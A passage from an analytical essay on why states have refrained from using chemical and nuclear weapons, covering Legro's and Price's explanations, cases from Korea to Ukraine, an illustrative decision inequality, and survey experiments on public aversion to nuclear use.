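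The ban was also a rule among states that considered themselves civilised, since it originally covered only wars between its members. Price thinks this helps to explain why Europeans could watch Italy gas Ethiopians and still expect to fight one another without gas. This is a persuasive reading of what Reed and the Italians said, but the peoples whom Europeans called uncivilised were also unable to retaliate, which could instead explain why gas was used against them. The Pacific war counts against Price's explanation. American propaganda portrayed the Japanese as savages, and Japan could do little to answer American gas, yet the United States did not use it.

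### Legro's comparison of the three limits

*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and chemical warfare in the Second World War. Jeffrey Legro wanted to explain why the same governments broke the limits on the first two but kept the limit on the third. He tested three explanations using documents from Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. If the balance of power decided the matter, each state should have dropped a limit when doing so gave it an advantage. If international norms decided it, the clearest and best-established rules should have lasted longest. Legro's own explanation was the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. He identified these beliefs from the services' prewar plans and training, so that he was not inferring them from the wartime conduct he wanted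 to explain.

| Limit | Rule in 1939 | What the armed forces had prepared for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing merchant crews | Detailed, and accepted by all the main naval powers | Germany's U-boat arm planned to attack trade; Britain's navy was built around battleships | Germany dropped it within months, Britain in the spring of 1940 and the United States on its first day at war |
| Sparing cities | No agreed rule, only conditional promises | Britain's bombers meant to break the enemy's will; Germany's mostly supported the army | Gave way in stages from 1939 |
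| Not using gas first | Short and clear, with a right of reply; the United States and Japan had not ratified it | Mainly defence and retaliation | Held in Europe; Japan broke it in China |

Legro found that culture predicted the results better than either alternative. The submarine rule was the most precise of the three, and it failed almost at once. Gas offered advantages to several armies at different times, but services that had never planned to use it did not. His theory also explains why accidents did not lead to gas warfare. A Polish mustard-gas mine killed German soldiers at Jasło in September 1939, and in December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs at Bari, Italy, poisoning hundreds of people. Either incident could have been as good a pretext for escalation as the stray bombs on London, but neither was used because nobody in command was looking for one.

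The main objection to Legro's argument is that the norm may itself have shaped military culture. Price and Tannenwald agree that armies were unprepared for gas, but argue that this was because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, Legro has described how the taboo worked, not a rival explanation for why gas was withheld. His best reply is the submarine rule, which had just as much legal backing but did not change what the German navy prepared to do.

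Some of the evidence also fits his theory badly. The American navy was built around battleships too, yet it planned unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor. In 1945 soldiers, including Marshall and General Douglas MacArthur, wanted to use gas, and a politician's pledge stood in their way. With only three weapons and four countries to compare, almost any theory can account for most of the cases. Culture is a useful guide to what an armed service will suggest to its government in the first months of a war, but less so to what it will want after years of casualties.

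The threat of retaliation and a lack of preparation together best explain why gas was withheld in Europe. Leaders who considered using it were told that the enemy would respond in kind and that their own forces had better weapons than gas. Those other weapons were better partly because the ban had discouraged armies from developing gas between the wars. Moral aversion therefore probably had more effect before 1939 than when leaders were deciding whether to use gas, except in Washington, where Roosevelt's own aversion mattered directly.

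### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

States have used chemical weapons in several wars since 1945. Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s. American forces in Vietnam used large quantities of tear gas, which the US government said the Geneva Protocol did not cover. Iraq went much further in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, attacking Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents. In March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people.

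For years Iraq denied using gas. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that these denials helped to confirm that using gas was aberrant. When Iraq admitted it in 1988, its leaders said they supported the general rule but had a right to defend their territory. Neither they nor the Italians before them revived the German claim of 1915 that gas was as humane as artillery. But a norm that makes governments lie about using gas can still fail to stop them from using it. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas without imposing sanctions, and the United States went on giving Iraq military intelligence.

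The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production or possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans all three. It now has 193 members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. Syria's government and its opponents each denied responsibility. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because of those denials and the widespread outcry. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up some 1,300 tons of chemicals.

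Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. One, on Douma in April 2018, killed 43 people by the investigators' count and at least 70 according to Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare*. Syria and Russia denied that one too. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian facilities in response, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

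The taboo did not stop Syria's government from using gas when it was fighting for its survival, even after it had been caught once. But the taboo survived in the sense that other states punished Syria for using sarin and did not imitate it. They may have held back partly because gas has modest military value against modern armies. The taboo would have faced a harder test if gas had won the war for Syria.

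In Ukraine, the agents are weaker and the case is less clear. The United States accused Russia in May 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using tear gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that such attacks had become common. The OPCW has reported finding CS, a tear gas that police use against crowds, in several sets of samples from the front line, but has not said who used it. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

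The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot immediately tell which gas it is and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that soldiers who leave cover to escape the gas become easy targets for ordinary weapons. CS, a common tear gas, kills few people by itself, so attacks with it have caused far less outrage than the sarin attack on Ghouta. If armies can use it for years without serious consequences, the ban on nerve agents may stay firm while the use of less deadly chemicals becomes accepted. Gas use in the First World War also began with tear gas, in 1914, and chlorine followed within nine months.

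## How the nuclear taboo restrains a leader

In 1945 the atomic bomb could have become a weapon that states kept using, like the bomber, or one they held in reserve, like poison gas, which the main armies had kept in storage through the Second World War. The Franck report, in which a group of atomic scientists argued that June against dropping the bomb on Japan, compared it with gas and suggested that public disapproval might one day make the bomb unusable too. American officials disliked this idea. When news of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department tried to play them down. Tannenwald thinks it did so partly because people might class the bomb with poison gas.

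Over the next 46 years, nuclear states fought, or came close to fighting, several opponents that had no nuclear weapons, but never used the bomb against them. Most of the evidence about why comes from the United States, which considered using the bomb more often than any other country and later declassified many of the discussions.

### Truman and Korea

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later put the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission instead of the armed forces.

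North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and China intervened that autumn, so American forces twice faced possible defeat. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but had little ability to use it against the United States. On 30 November Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide on it. According to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), this was untrue, but it caused such alarm that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with him.

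The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave military reasons for not using the atomic bomb in Korea. They had few bombs and wanted them for a war in Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that a bomb that failed to win a battle would no longer frighten anyone. A State Department officer objected to the kind of weapon, regardless of how many people it would kill. He warned in November that even if an atomic attack did the same damage as a conventional one, the world would react quite differently, because it saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

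Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the military reasons depended partly on this feeling. Officers who favoured using the bomb found plenty of targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. American troops had no training for a nuclear battle, partly because Truman had shown little interest in preparing for one. This resembles the argument that armies lacked good gas weapons in 1939 because the ban had discouraged them from developing any. Tannenwald's argument is plausible, but it doesn't make the military reasons false. The stockpile was small, at about 250 bombs in 1949.

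Truman's own refusals are better evidence. The air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had the largest American conventional bomb dropped on a dam on the Yalu River. It barely damaged the dam, and Vandenberg reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it. Truman refused to use one. Yet in April 1951 Washington gave General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, authority to use atomic weapons in response to a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea. Truman found the bomb abhorrent but could imagine circumstances in which Ridgway would use it.

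### Dulles tries to remove the taboo

President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and wanted to get rid of it. At a National Security Council meeting on 31 March 1953, Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. In a remark that stayed secret until 1996, Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb because of world opinion at the time. He wanted to change that opinion, since the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use.

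Eisenhower and Dulles made these complaints in private, so they weren't bluffing an enemy, and they had no wish to find a taboo. Their complaints are therefore some of the best evidence that one existed. The taboo didn't stop them from planning, however. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a large attack on China if the truce talks failed. General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, said American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches, then hit them with atomic weapons, which would have broken the taboos against both chemical and nuclear weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms within weeks, long before the attack was due to start. Tannenwald concedes that Chinese choices partly explain the outcome, and claims only that the taboo prevented a casual decision and gained time.

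Dulles kept trying, and on 7 October 1953 he told the council that they had to find some way to "remove the taboo" on using the bomb. Soon afterwards Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions. Schelling (2005), in his economics Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, regards this as more rhetoric than fact. A president cannot abolish a taboo by declaring it gone, because it exists in other people's minds.

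In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and officials in Washington discussed saving it with three small atomic bombs. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser, suggests in his history of nuclear decisions that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also hoped such an attack would make atomic weapons acceptable. The United States did not use the bombs, and the garrison surrendered in May. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose quoted him as refusing to use "those awful things" on Asians for a second time in ten years, but researchers have since questioned many of the interviews Ambrose claimed to have held with him.

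The Taiwan Strait crisis gave Dulles a better opportunity to end the taboo. In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, a small island held by the Nationalists on Taiwan. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Schelling points out that an invasion fleet would have been an ideal target for this purpose, since it would have contained only soldiers, at sea or on empty beaches. But if China had won without the United States firing the nuclear artillery, the taboo would have become much stronger. China did not invade. When it shelled Quemoy again in 1958, American air commanders planned atomic attacks on Chinese airfields, but Eisenhower told them that they would have to begin with conventional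 bombs.

Eisenhower told Dulles that year that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed their nuclear policy. He saw this opposition as a disadvantage that he may have been willing to accept, but nobody knows whether he was, because China settled in 1953 and did not invade in 1955.

### Johnson's nineteen years

In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson defended the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that Dulles had called false. "Make no mistake," he said. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." For "19 peril-filled years", he went on, no nation had used the atom against another, and to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had spoken of small "conventional" nuclear weapons, so the speech was partly an attack on a rival. But the attack could help Johnson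 only if voters accepted the distinction, which suggests how far Dulles had failed to discredit it.

Schelling finds two mechanisms in Johnson's words. The first is that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is all-or-nothing. By the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so a limit based on the size of the explosion would have allowed some nuclear weapons. But people could always argue about the next size up. A ban on all nuclear weapons avoids that argument, and everyone can see when somebody has broken it. Schelling mentions that people sometimes compared this to a recovering alcoholic, for whom even one small drink is serious.

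Soldiers observe other limits of this kind. During the Korean War, the Americans did not bomb airfields in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombers flew from North Korea. Chinese aircraft from Manchuria therefore touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

People who valued the nuclear line opposed anything that might blur it, even things that looked harmless. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Critics objected that it would be too tempting to use. In the 1970s engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without feeling any need to explain why.

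His other mechanism is that the record of non-use becomes more valuable as it gets longer. Johnson spoke as though nuclear states had built up an investment over nineteen years and would lose it with a single use. Nothing done in 1964 could take those years back, but using a nuclear weapon would destroy the expectation that nobody would use one the next year either. Each year without nuclear use made that expectation firmer, so a president had more to lose by breaking the record.

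Schelling thinks the Soviet Union came to share the nuclear taboo. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear, so the spending shows that Soviet planners thought a conventional phase was possible and worth preparing for. Fear of American missiles would have been reason enough to want the aircraft, so they aren't evidence that the planners felt any revulsion at nuclear weapons.

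### How the bomb became illegitimate

A clear line is easy to keep once it exists, but Schelling's argument doesn't explain why people drew the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Eisenhower had proposed drawing it between military and civilian targets, a distinction with a longer history in the laws of war. Tannenwald argues that people had to create and defend the nuclear line, often against the wishes of the United States.

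The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The definition put the bomb in the same category as gas, as the War Department had feared, although American officials had helped draft the phrase.

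The Soviet Union regularly proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons while it was building its own. It would have given up little under a ban, since the United States was far ahead. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council organised the Stockholm petition against the bomb, which gathered 500 million signatures. Many signatories lived in communist countries, where they could hardly refuse to sign. But the campaign also appealed to people elsewhere, and protest grew during the 1950s as hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout. States without nuclear weapons kept bringing resolutions to the General Assembly. The United States and its allies voted against a ban on use, but they felt they had to take part in disarmament talks to look respectable, and the talks gave their critics more occasions to condemn the bomb.

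Tannenwald also points to habit and the consciences of individual leaders, including Truman. Non-use that began for other reasons, such as a shortage of bombs, became a convention and then an obligation. In an interview with SGI Quarterly, she said that the taboo reflects both morality and self-interest. Unlike a purely strategic account, hers explains why the norm grew even though the United States, the leading nuclear power, spent years resisting a limit on its main weapon. Self-interest does explain why the Soviet Union and the non-nuclear states promoted the norm, so her evidence shows that weaker states can create a norm that suits them, but not that the norm was ever free of interests.

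### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using a nuclear weapon, although it had thousands and North Vietnam had none. Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson during the war, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields there, quite possibly killing fewer people than the war did. He said fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little, if at all.

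Fear of a wider war mattered. An attack on North Vietnam might bring in China's army, and the Joint Chiefs advised in 1964 that nuclear weapons would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop that army. Johnson's civilian advisers did not want to have to decide whether to use them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, also warned Johnson that the world would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against nonwhite people.

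In 1965, in something close to an experiment, Samuel Cohen described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American military. The weapons would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional munitions at the enemy. Their effects on the target would be entirely conventional, and in one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The technology intrigued the planners, but they unanimously opposed using it. Cohen concluded that they considered it taboo to set off any nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of where it exploded or what it hit.

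Nobody in that room could have objected that the weapon would poison Vietnamese villages with fallout. They may still have worried about precedent, and they were only discussing an idea. But their reaction is what we would expect from people who observe a taboo, as in the earlier example of the desert bunker.

Others in the government came closer to weighing the option. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with low-yield nuclear weapons, which the author called "virtually unthinkable". Early in 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of leaks, but rumours spread anyway, and the White House denied them. Johnson kept asking his generals to assure him that they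 had enough conventional forces, so that he would never have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald concludes that Richard Nixon did not share the taboo but that other people's revulsion restrained him. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, worked on a plan called Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railways. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, reportedly opposed nuclear use mainly because it might cost Nixon the 1972 election. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a crisis, while Nixon said he had considered it four times. Tannenwald also quotes Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, who insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision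 not to use nuclear weapons, and that using them would have been wrong and militarily undesirable. She doubts this, since by 1997 a moral objection made him look better than a political one.

### Wars against opponents without the bomb

Real wars rarely test the taboo as cleanly as the desert bunker example does, because most opponents without nuclear weapons were backed by a state that had them.

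| War or crisis | Who might have retaliated | What besides a taboo could explain restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | The Soviet Union, mainly by invading Western Europe | Few bombs at first, then a truce |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | The Soviet Union, with a small arsenal | It was a French war |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958 | The Soviet Union | China did not invade |
| Vietnam, 1964–69 | The Soviet Union, and China after its first test in October 1964 | Fear of a wider war with China |
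| Israel, 1973 | The Soviet Union | The Israeli army recovered within days |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Nobody, realistically | Scattered guerrillas, and a defeat that Moscow could survive |
| Iraq, 1991 | Nobody | An easy conventional victory |

Of the nuclear-armed states, Israel came nearest to a desperate war. When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, it probably had a small, undeclared nuclear arsenal. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers present, recalled decades later that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration the next day, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. This is one man's memory of a meeting he didn't attend in full, and apart from any taboo, Meir had good strategic reasons to refuse, because the Soviet Union backed Egypt. If he remembered correctly, a minister could still propose the nuclear option on the second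 day of a war and be refused by the prime minister.

The Soviet Union lost nearly 15,000 soldiers over nine years in Afghanistan and then withdrew. Schelling never read or heard any public discussion of whether the Soviets might use nuclear weapons to avoid that humiliation, and he believes nobody would have thought of it. If he is right, a taboo would be expected to have this effect. But Soviet officers may have discussed the option in private, and even without a taboo they had a reason to reject it, because nuclear weapons would have been poorly suited to fighting guerrillas in the mountains.

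Iraq in 1991 is the clearest case. It had no nuclear weapons or nuclear protector, and its army stood in open desert. American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Schelling was confident that if Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American forces and the president had decided to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons. But President George H. W. Bush had privately decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas. He decided this before any such attack had killed anyone, when the decision was easiest to make. His officials kept making vague nuclear threats that he did not intend to carry out, so whatever restrained him applied much more to using nuclear weapons than to threatening to use them.

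Mueller argued that states without the bomb fought nuclear powers because they did not expect escalation. Tannenwald suggests they were confident because they knew about the taboo and relied on it. *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020) reports a workshop at which she argued that the taboo reinforces deterrence between nuclear states and weakens it against everyone else, though she called the second claim speculative. Her explanation should be treated with caution because China attacked in 1950, when the taboo had barely formed. Argentina, which seized the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, also had limited aims and could have expected nuclear restraint simply because so little was at stake for Britain.

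### What else could explain the record

Fear of retaliation best explains restraint in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An article in War on the Rocks extends this explanation to the whole Cold War, arguing that leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike because it would clearly bring retaliation. But such fear cannot explain restraint against Iraq, and Bundy denied that it explained restraint in Vietnam.

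A stronger rival explanation is that nuclear weapons have limited military use. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1991, wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, which found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had such good conventional alternatives because it had come to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable and had paid for substitutes. *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace* (2024) argues that a state losing to a non-nuclear enemy might be tempted by even a small chance that a nuclear strike would turn the war, so poor military value alone should not have prevented nuclear use in every case.

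Leaders may also fear that other states will copy them. *Atomic Aversion* found this to be the main reason Americans gave for opposing nuclear use. But this fear explains little of leaders' restraint before about 1960. Schelling does not recall anyone thinking it important during the Korean War, and Tannenwald finds little evidence of it in the records before the early 1960s, when American officials began to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Dulles and Eisenhower worried about world opinion years before the danger of setting a precedent became a common argument.

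In *The Contingent Taboo*, written for a symposium on Tannenwald's work, the political scientist Scott Sagan, like Paul, sees a tradition of prudence that a bad enough situation would end. The American records mostly support his view of leaders, since Ridgway's conditional authority, the plan of May 1953 and Duck Hook are all hard to reconcile with an absolute prohibition. The same records support Tannenwald's view of other people, whose disgust would largely have caused the consequences that Eisenhower and Nixon feared.

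Goddard and Larkin object to treating the taboo as a single rule that is either strong or weak. Leaders face several norms at once and can appeal to whichever suits them. In 1949 American admirals and air force generals fought over money for nuclear bombers, and both sides made moral arguments. One side condemned attacks on civilians, and the other invoked self-defence. Eisenhower also made a moral argument when he spoke of strictly military targets, as did General James Gavin, a promoter of battlefield nuclear weapons, when he complained that the United States had lacked the "moral courage" to use them in Korea.

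The interview *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) describes how the taboo would conflict directly with the aim of reducing harm if a small nuclear strike would kill fewer people than a conventional campaign. Bundy thought Vietnam might have been such a case. The United States observed the taboo there but dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshimas. A leader can therefore respect the taboo and still kill enormous numbers of people, and Tannenwald herself suggests that one effect of the taboo is to shield other weapons from criticism.

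### The leader's choice as an inequality

A simple inequality shows how these explanations fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A leader refrains from using a nuclear weapon as long as

*G* < *pD* + *M* + *V*

*G* is what the leader expects to gain from using a nuclear weapon, compared with the best alternative and leaving out any retaliation. *pD* is the expected damage from retaliation, which is the probability of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. *M* is the moral and political harm the leader expects, including a guilty conscience and other people's outrage. *V* is the value of keeping the record of non-use unbroken.

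In the small war, the opponent has no nuclear weapons and only a distant protector. In the larger war, a nuclear-armed enemy is about to bring down the leader's regime. The leader values survival at 1,000 points and thinks a nuclear strike would make survival 40 percentage points more likely, so *G* is 400.

| | Small war | War that threatens the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from use, *G* | 20 | 400 |
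| Expected retaliation, *pD* | 1% × 600 = 6 | 40% × 600 = 240 |
| Moral and political cost, *M* | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the unbroken record, *V* | 25 | 25 |
| Total cost of use | 61 | 295 |
| Decision | Refrain | Use |

In the small war, retaliation alone would not stop the leader, because 6 is less than 20, but the moral cost and the record would. In the larger war, the same 55 points are too few to stop the leader on their own. The leader would refrain only if the chance of retaliation were above 57.5 percent, compared with about 67 percent if *M* and *V* were zero. The taboo and the tradition still make the difference when the chance falls between those figures, but fear of retaliation is the main restraint. A leader who expects to be dead or in prison within a month may also care less about the record and world opinion, which would narrow the gap.

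Dulles and Johnson differed partly in the sign of *V*. Johnson treated the record of non-use as an asset. Dulles thought each year of non-use made American weapons less useful, so he saw breaking the record as a benefit. If *V* is −10 in the small war, the total cost falls to 26, barely above the gain of 20. On these numbers, only other people's outrage would have restrained Dulles, and he was trying to reduce it.

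A strict taboo doesn't fit the inequality, because a leader who observes one never makes the calculation. Cohen's audience at the State Department behaved like this. Sagan's contingent taboo would mean that leaders don't make the calculation in ordinary wars but start to when the consequences of defeat become severe enough. The cases from 1950 to 1991 cannot show how severe they must be, since the United States and the Soviet Union could survive the wars they chose to lose, and Israel's danger passed within days.

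## How firmly the public and officials hold the nuclear taboo

Eisenhower and Nixon refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because they expected their use to outrage other people. A president today has the same reason only if people would still be outraged and officials would take notice. Political scientists have mostly used surveys to study whether this is so. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) count about ninety academic articles on the nuclear taboo from the past decade in *Atomic responsiveness*, more than 40 percent of them based mainly on surveys.

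### How a survey experiment isolates the weapon

Someone who tells a pollster that nuclear weapons are wrong may be thinking of dead civilians, fallout, retaliation or the bomb itself. To separate these reasons, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups and give each group almost the same story about a crisis. If the stories differ only in the weapon and the groups answer differently, the weapon caused the difference. Researchers can also keep the weapon the same and vary only its chance of success or the number of people it would kill.

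Under a strict taboo, a nuclear strike should gain no support by becoming more effective. *Atomic Aversion*, the 2013 study by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested this on a sample of Americans. They read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. Either attack would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39 percent when the conventional attack's chance fell to 70 percent, and to about 51 percent when it fell to 45. (An early account of what seems to be the same experiment, which Farley (2011), in *Where is the Nuclear Taboo?*, passed on, already had a small majority at 70 percent.)

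Roughly four in five Americans avoided the nuclear weapon when the attack was just as likely to succeed without it, but many of them changed their minds when avoiding it made the attack more likely to fail. Military advantage could outweigh their aversion to nuclear weapons.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) presented a choice involving many more deaths. In its scenario, the United States was fighting a ground war in Iran, and the president could either continue the invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent of Americans preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. Even with two million dead, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president used it. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog call this result startling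 in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*. Approval was higher than preference because some people who would not have chosen the strike would still have supported a president who ordered it.

These answers cast at least as much doubt on the strength of the norm against killing civilians as on that of the nuclear taboo, because the share who preferred bombing fell by only about eight percentage points when the death toll rose twentyfold.

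In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested a similar story in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes the story, a mock newspaper article about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital. A nuclear strike would have a 90 percent chance of stopping them and a conventional strike 45 percent, and either would kill 2,700 people. The French were as willing as Americans to use the nuclear weapon, the Israelis were at least as willing, and the British were less willing.

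In all three studies the enemy had no usable nuclear weapon. Other researchers found much less support for nuclear strikes on North Korea or Russia, which suggests that fear of retaliation restrains the public too. A few sentences of extra information can also reduce support. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the legal and ethical rules against targeting civilians, fewer backed bombing the Iranian city. Support also fell when Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells vividly described what a nuclear explosion does to people. The War Prevention Initiative, summarising Koch and Wells's 2021 study, calls the taboo fragile because without such a description a majority of Americans were sometimes willing to use the bomb.

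### An experiment with six weapons

The early experiments usually offered one nuclear and one conventional option. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) instead used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each one matters. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the American military was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. The strikes varied in the weapon used (nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber), the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent compared ten pairs of strikes, rating each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval)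 and picking one from each pair.

| Change to the strike, with everything else equal | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| Chance of success 95 percent instead of 65 | +0.18 |
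| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Using a nuclear weapon lowered approval about five times as much as the higher chance of success raised it. By these figures, a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success and massive casualties has an approval score of 2.84 − 0.57 = 2.27. A nuclear strike on the same factory with a 95 percent chance of success and only "some" deaths has a score of 2.84 − 0.91 + 0.18 = 2.11, so Americans approved of it less even though it was more likely to work and would kill fewer people. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with the higher chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with the lower chance, they rejected the nuclear strike 76 percent of the time.

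Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence on support. When asked, 71.4 percent of respondents called the number of deaths very important, and 57.6 percent said the same of the type of weapon. But switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon changed their ratings more than going from "some" deaths to a massive number. People may find it easier to justify an aversion by pointing to the victims than to the kind of weapon.

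The experiment is the best survey evidence for a taboo, but two other explanations could account for part of the result. One is that respondents may have feared a nuclear reply, since China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues play this down because respondents thought a serious counterattack was about as likely after a conventional strike as after a chemical one, and slightly less likely after a nuclear strike than after a biological one. However, the researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, and respondents may have expected a much worse one after a nuclear strike.

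Respondents may also have doubted what they read about casualties. In a version of the analysis that lets the effect of deaths differ between weapons, going from "some" to massive casualties lowers approval of a conventional strike by about 0.72 points and of a nuclear strike by only about 0.30. If people assume that any nuclear explosion kills huge numbers, they imagined more deaths from the nuclear strike even when the text gave the same toll for both, and part of their apparent aversion to the weapon is concern for its victims.

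Researchers also disagree about which weapon people hate most. Smetana and others found in 2023 that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, perhaps because they associated gas with "rogue" states.

### Why ordinary polls look more reassuring

People overwhelmingly oppose using nuclear weapons when pollsters ask about them without describing a crisis. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong, while 10 percent agreed that they are just more powerful and that using them may sometimes be appropriate.

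They then asked the 81 percent why. Just over half cited harm to civilians, 15 percent cited retaliation, 8 percent cited the precedent, and another 8 percent cited environmental damage. Only 18 percent, or about 15 percent of the whole sample, said that using nuclear weapons is immoral in itself or illegal. Most of the others had said "always" but gave reasons that depend on the consequences, and a scenario with a small strike in an empty desert could remove those reasons.

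Sukin and colleagues found the same mixture in a much larger survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. There was broad support for both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament, often from the same person. In an earlier American survey, 65 percent favoured eliminating nuclear weapons by treaty. Such answers can be sincere, because someone can think a world without nuclear weapons would be safer and still want them used in a desperate war.

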